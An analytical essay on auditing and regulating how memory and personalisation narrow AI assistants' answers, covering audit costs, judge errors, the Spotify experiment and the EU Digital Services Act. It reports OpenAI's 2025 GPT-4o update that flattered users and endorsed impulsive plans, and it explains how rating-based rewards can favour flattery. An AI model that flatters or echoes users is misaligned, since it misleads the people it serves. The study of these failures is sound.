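To check whether personalisation has narrowed the answers to a request, a developer can generate ten answers with the profile and ten without, use a model to group them into classes, and compare the class entropy of the two sets. This measures narrowing directly, so it works whether or not the request or the answers look unusual. Generating and grouping 20 answers is far too much work to do for every request, but it is practical for a regular sample of a few thousand.

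The check is even easier for recommender systems because the list already exists. *Mitigating Filter Bubbles within Deep Recommender Systems* (2022) applies the same diversity metric to a user's recommendations and to the history that produced them. It cites an earlier finding that 30% of Twitter users got recommendations that were less varied than their own profiles. Because the system helped to shape the user's history, a list that is even narrower than that history is a clear warning.

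The one real advantage of OOD detection is speed. It needs only a single score per request, so it can act before the user sees an answer, whereas a test on a sample can only prompt the developer to change the system later. The two could be combined, using a detector or a gate like Jang and colleagues' to control when a preference is withheld and a direct measurement to check whether this restores any variety. A fairly simple experiment would be to add a gate to the memory systems in Tan and colleagues' benchmark and report how much class entropy it recovers and how often it drops a preference on requests where the user's taste should determine the answer.

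## Technical and commercial obstacles to deployment

Auditors can compare an assistant's answers with and without a user's profile using existing technology, but they have to pay for the extra answers, rely on a model to judge them and handle private conversations. The bigger obstacle is probably commercial, because the metrics companies use to choose between product versions can improve while the variety of answers falls.

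### What an audit costs

Auditing a request means generating 20 extra answers, ten with the user's profile and ten without. If a company audits one request in 1,000, it generates about 2% more answers. A judge model then reads all 20 and sorts them into classes. Reading text usually costs less than writing it. If it costs a fifth as much, judging adds the cost of four more answers per audit, bringing the total increase in cost to about 2.4%.

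A company that only wants an average needs far fewer generations, because the precision of an average depends on how many requests the company audits and hardly at all on how many it receives. Suppose the change in class entropy varies between requests with a standard deviation of 1 bit. An audit of 2,000 requests would usually estimate the average change to within about 0.04 bits. The five memory systems in MemBubble lowered entropy by 0.27 to 0.58 bits, so the audit would easily detect effects of that size. It would take 40,000 generations, equal to 0.04% of the daily requests of a service that answers 100 million a day.

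Measuring narrowing for individual users is much more expensive than measuring the average. If a user makes ten requests a day, an audit of one request in 1,000 would sample one of hers about every 100 days. Auditing 20 of her 300 monthly requests would require generating 400 extra answers, which would more than double the cost of serving her. Companies can therefore afford to measure the average narrowing that memory causes, but not to find out which users it affects most.

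Some requests can't be repeated safely. An assistant that sends emails or books tables must not do so 20 times, so the auditor has to simulate those actions or leave such requests out.

Removing the profile also shortens the prompt, and Jain and colleagues' test with irrelevant conversations suggested that a change in length can alter the answers by itself. A careful audit would therefore add ten answers generated with irrelevant text of the same length in place of the profile, raising the extra generation from 2% to 3%.

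### When the judge is wrong

The six annotators who checked PRISK agreed with its useful-answer sets 84% of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, agreement was about 85% for sycophancy scores and 90% for irrelevant personal references. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the annotators could already see the verdicts they were checking. For the useful-answer sets, they checked only the options the judge had included, so they wouldn't have caught useful options it had left out.

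Suppose a judge that looks for sycophancy is right 84% of the time, both for sycophantic answers and for the rest. Then

measured difference = (0.84 + 0.84 − 1) × true difference = 0.68 × true difference

If 20% of answers are sycophantic without a profile and 30% with one, the judge would label about 30% and 36% as sycophantic. The company would overestimate sycophancy in both cases but underestimate the profile's effect by about a third.

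Errors that the judge makes equally often with and without a user profile can hide part of a difference between the two conditions, but they don't create one on average. Errors that depend on the profile can create a false difference. If the judge wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers without a profile but 20% of those that mention the user's job, a company could measure an increase in sycophancy of four percentage points even if its assistant was never sycophantic. Hiding the condition from the judge helps only partly, since details in a personalised answer often reveal it.

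These errors make an absolute limit hard to enforce. An assistant that never flattered anyone would still score 16% with the first judge, and the score would change if the company switched to another judge. A limit on the difference between answers with and without a profile would be more robust.

### Private conversations

Auditing whether a system reinforces users' existing views requires data on those views, and labelling them creates a record of people's politics or religion. EU data-protection law gives such information special protection. Anthropic keeps this kind of information out of Claude's memory by default.

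Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, expects audits of conversations for diversity of perspective to raise "massive privacy challenges", because people tell assistants about their routines, intimate preferences and vulnerabilities. Joshi also argues that it is hard to hold an assistant solely responsible for a lack of variety, because the user and the assistant create the conversation together. This second objection is weaker against a test that compares answers given with and without a user profile. Both sets of answers respond to the same request, so the user's wording can't explain an average difference between them.

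Auditors can avoid some privacy problems by testing with invented users. Wang and colleagues used synthetic memories partly for this reason. They could also reverse an invented user's preference and see whether the answer reversed too, without learning any real person's opinions. But each of their invented users has a complete profile with ten attributes, while a real assistant may store a lot about someone's cooking and nothing about her finances. A company could make the test more realistic by asking volunteers for permission to use the memories its assistant has stored about them. It could also have software label users' views during the audit and keep only the totals, although the software would still be processing sensitive information.

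### What outsiders can't see

Independent researchers rarely have access to a company's logs. Even donated chat histories, like those Dash and colleagues studied, contain only the answers people received, so researchers can't use them to see what the assistant would have written without memory.

Researchers can open new accounts and build up memories by hand, as Karadal and Keküllüoğlu did, but this produces only a few artificial users. They can also attach a published memory system to a commercial model, as Tan and colleagues did. This allows thousands of tests, but it doesn't test the memory feature that people use.

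The most promising option for outside researchers may be to recruit volunteers who repeat the same request in ordinary chats and in memory-free ones. With 200 volunteers, five requests each and 20 answers per request, researchers would collect 20,000 answers from real profiles. They would need software to automate most of the work, and would have to trust that the memory-free mode uses nothing from a volunteer's profile.

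### More listening, less variety

The Spotify experiment in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* shows how a company can profit from narrowing it did not intend. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen to 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. For one group, a model chose the podcasts from each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group got the most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. Spotify's only aim with both sets of recommendations was to increase podcast listening.

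| Outcome | Change with personalisation |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| Users who streamed at least one podcast | +36.3% |
| Entropy of podcast categories, among people who streamed | −11.5% |
| Entropy of podcast categories, all users | +21.2% |
| Differences between users' mixes of categories | +6.0% |

Streams rose from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 users. The researchers estimate that the whole increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast, and that those who would have listened anyway streamed slightly fewer.

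Personalisation changed who listened, so the 11.5% fall in individual diversity is not a causal estimate. Someone who tries one podcast about football has an entropy of zero and lowers the average, even though their listening has not narrowed. The researchers made a separate estimate for people who would have streamed podcasts in either group, using age, gender and length of membership to identify them. Their entropy fell by 0.07 nats, or about 0.1 bits. Part of this fall may be due to their streaming slightly fewer podcasts, but it is better evidence than the 11.5% figure that the recommendations narrowed what people heard.

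The third and fourth rows show opposite results from the same experiment. The fourth counts people who streamed nothing as having zero diversity, so recruiting new listeners raises the average. A company could truthfully announce that personalisation had increased the diversity of its users' listening by 21%, even though the people who would have listened anyway were hearing a narrower mix. Auditors therefore need to know which users a figure includes.

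Greater differences between users may benefit a platform and lesser-known podcasters. Personalisation spread listening more evenly across podcasts, away from the biggest hits. A company can therefore present the change as supporting diversity, which is true of the catalogue as a whole.

The effects shrank quickly after the experiment. This may be because people's tastes had not changed, but Spotify also gave everyone the personalised version about three weeks later, which would have narrowed the gap anyway. The results don't generalise to every recommender. The paper cites a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) in which recommendations had a neutral or positive effect on individual diversity but reduced overall diversity.

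### When users reward agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, including one to memory, had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

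Giving user ratings even a small weight in the training score can change which answer training favours. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 in user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.95. Training on quality alone would favour the balanced answer. If quality counts for 80% of the total and ratings for 20%, the balanced answer scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 and the flattering one scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.83, so training would favour the flattering answer.

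The tests before launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

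The account doesn't include how much users preferred the new version, so it can't show how strongly ratings favour agreement. It does show that a company can trust favourable ratings over a warning from its own staff. A rating given straight after an answer also can't reflect later harm. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became more certain that they were right in a quarrel, and someone who feels that way has little reason to press thumbs-down.

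OpenAI admitted in its first statement, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In response, it added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. The same process could include a test for narrowing.

But sycophancy was easier to catch than narrowing would be. Users could see the flattery and post examples of it, and Willison describes journalists already looking to write about the problem. With narrowing, users don't see what the assistant leaves out, such as a restaurant it didn't suggest, so they have no example to post. OpenAI's remedies for sycophancy may also lead to more personalisation. The company argues in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can’t capture every preference".

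OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase. Later benchmarks found more sycophancy with memory in many models, although they tested different systems.

### Memory and advertising

Memory gives people a reason to stay with one provider. An assistant that knows a user's diet, job and half-finished projects can be more useful than a rival that knows nothing about them, even if the rival has a better model. A company that expects memory to keep its customers has little reason to publish a figure showing how much variety memory removes from its assistant's answers. It also has a reason to turn memory on by default and to store more.

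This advantage was probably modest with the older kind of memory. The 65 people with saved memories in the donated ChatGPT data averaged about 32 entries each. At 100 characters per entry, that is about 3,200 characters, which a user could paste into another assistant's instructions in a minute. Personalisation based on years of conversations is harder to move. European users can request their data, but another assistant would have to process the whole archive and might draw different conclusions from it.

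A user's loyalty to one company could reduce narrowing or make it worse. The company can risk suggesting things she may not like, while a new rival has to please her at once. But the company also has less reason to fix a narrow product, since she would have to start again elsewhere if she left.

Advertising adds another incentive. In summer 2026, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Every extra conversation costs the company money under a flat subscription, but with advertising it can also bring in revenue, so the company has more reason to maximise use, as video and news feeds do. Advertising also makes detailed profiles more valuable, because assistants often store users' desires and goals, which are the kind of information advertisers want.

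Advertisers don't necessarily want narrow answers. A company launching a new product wants to reach people who have never bought anything like it, and an assistant used for many purposes offers more places to show ads. The greater risk is that the company running the assistant will judge changes to memory by how much they increase use, as Spotify did with its podcast recommendations.

### Whether variety pays in the long run

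Narrowing may cost companies money if users eventually get bored and leave. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* cites a 2020 study of Spotify by Anderson and colleagues, who found that users with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. Users who diversified their listening did so by relying less on algorithmic recommendations.

This is the best commercial argument for measuring diversity, but the study was observational. People who love music probably listen more widely and keep their subscriptions, so pushing a casual listener towards more genres might not make her stay. The podcast researchers say that revenue could suffer in the long run if the relationship is causal.

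An ordinary A/B test could easily miss the revenue lost when narrower recommendations lead more subscribers to cancel. Suppose 4% of subscribers cancel each month, so that the average subscription lasts 25 months. If more varied recommendations cut cancellations to 3.8%, the average rises to 26.3 months, which is worth about 5% more revenue. In a two-week test with 50,000 people in each group, about 1,000 would cancel in one group and 950 in the other, a difference that chance alone often produces. A 29% increase in streams from the narrower version would be obvious, so the company would probably choose that version even if doing so lost money in the long run.

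The calculation also assumes that variety affects cancellations immediately, but boredom may take months to set in. To test this, a company would have to give a random group of users more varied recommendations for a year or so and compare their cancellations with those of other users. Large platforms have enough users to do this. The same experiment could measure whether people stay longer with assistants that have less narrow memory systems. A positive result would probably do more to get companies to measure diversity than any appeal to democracy.

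Joshi is pessimistic about assistants, arguing that companies have an incentive to give users the answer they "paid for" because unfamiliar ideas take effort to understand and can be uncomfortable. This is plausible for questions about religion or politics, but less so for holidays and recipes, where people often want something new.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

A law could require companies to measure narrowing if they have little reason to do so themselves. The closest existing law in Europe is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles are relevant to personalisation.

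| Article | What a company must do | What it would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main criteria behind its recommendations and let users switch between any options it offers | Nothing about variety |
| 34 | Assess the risks its service creates at least once a year | Whatever it considers relevant to those risks |
| 35 | Take reasonable and effective steps against the risks it finds | Whether those steps work |
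| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling | Nothing about variety |

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) is the most promising provision for addressing narrowing. The risks that companies must assess under it include negative effects on freedom of expression and information, and on media pluralism. Companies must also assess these risks before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on them, and a redesigned memory system could well qualify. But the article doesn't specify a metric or set a minimum, so a company could report whichever measure of diversity makes its product look best.

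The text released by the Council of the EU (2022) also requires companies to pay for a yearly independent audit. Companies must publish their risk assessments and audit reports but may remove confidential information. An auditor can easily confirm that a company assessed the risk of narrowing but, without an agreed metric, has little basis for deciding whether the result is acceptable.

Article 38 doesn't require measurement, but it could make measurement easier, because a version without profiling gives outside researchers a comparison they usually lack. Few people will use that version unless it is easy to find. In a March complaint, the digital-rights group EDRi (2026) accused Google of making YouTube's non-profiling option counter-intuitive and difficult to reach. A regulator could check this by counting the steps needed to switch and measuring the share of users who do.

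### ChatGPT under the Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation. As of December 2026, one assistant, ChatGPT, falls under the strictest rules, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

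The category matters because Article 27 covers platforms and does not mention search engines. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, had argued that ChatGPT is both, since it searches the web and lets users share customised versions of the chatbot. On their view, OpenAI would have to assess the risks of both functions. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" but designated it only as a search engine.

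It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of people in the EU using its search function at 159.1 million, but note that most use of ChatGPT doesn't necessarily involve a web search. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess under Article 34. This matters for narrowing because memory also shapes answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. If the chat function falls outside the assessment, OpenAI could comply without examining the kind of narrowing that MemBubble measured.

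It is also unclear when Article 38 applies to chatbots. The Council's earlier text covered only platforms. The final wording, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, adds very large search engines, but still covers only companies that "use recommender systems". Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* notes that regulators have yet to clarify when a chatbot contains one. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* explains that ChatGPT selects sources when it searches but combines them into one answer, so users can't easily tell what it gave priority to. The article argues that using memory to shape answers should count as profiling.

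That seems right, since memory uses information about a person to determine what she sees. But it might change little in practice, because ChatGPT users can already turn memory off, and OpenAI could argue that this switch is the option the law requires.

The designation should help researchers more. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks and to check whether a company's remedies work. Other researchers can use data that is publicly accessible on the service, but this is less helpful for studying an assistant, whose answers appear in private chats. Even approved researchers may not be able to compare ChatGPT's answers with and without memory. A company can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, and no log contains the answers ChatGPT would have given without memory. Researchers would need OpenAI to generate those answers or let them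 do it.

### Rules against information cocoons

China regulates narrowing more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to let users delete the tags that describe them and turn off personalised recommendations. The rules also cover algorithms that generate content, so they can apply to assistants. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other agencies began a roughly three-month campaign against several abuses of algorithms. They told platforms to guard against "information cocoons", vary their recommendations more and stop pushing highly repetitive content.

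To follow the Chinese authorities' instructions, a company would have to measure how repetitive each user's feed is, for example by the share of items from the most common category. The European rules never mention this within-user diversity. A range of topics wouldn't guarantee a variety of opinions, however, because the Chinese authorities also restrict political speech. A feed could cover 20 topics and present only one view of each.

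The legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry also wants regulators to adopt "multiplicity" as a principle. Developers would have to design assistants that show users a range of options and narratives, or at least tell them that others exist (Hebrew University, *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview*, 2025). Shur-Ofry is concerned about standardised answers. When asked about important figures of the 19th century, for example, ChatGPT tended to name people such as Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria.

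Shur-Ofry suggests that companies let users raise a model's temperature easily or notify them that other answers are possible, and that regulators encourage a variety of AI systems so that people can get a second opinion. Judging by Tan and colleagues' test, the temperature control might do little to counter the narrowing caused by memory. A second opinion is more promising. Different models often give similar answers, but an assistant that knows nothing about the user at least won't narrow its answers around her profile.

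A notice rule is easier to defend than a duty to present particular views. Joshi warns that a government mandate to expose users to several perspectives would infringe freedom of speech. But a company could comply with a notice rule by adding the same sentence to every answer, and users would soon stop reading it. The regulator would need to test whether people who see the notice ask for alternatives.

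A multiplicity requirement would make a company measure how many different answers its assistant gives to open questions. To cover personalisation, regulators would have to define multiplicity for each user rather than across all users' answers. They could, for example, use the class entropy of ten answers generated with that user's profile.
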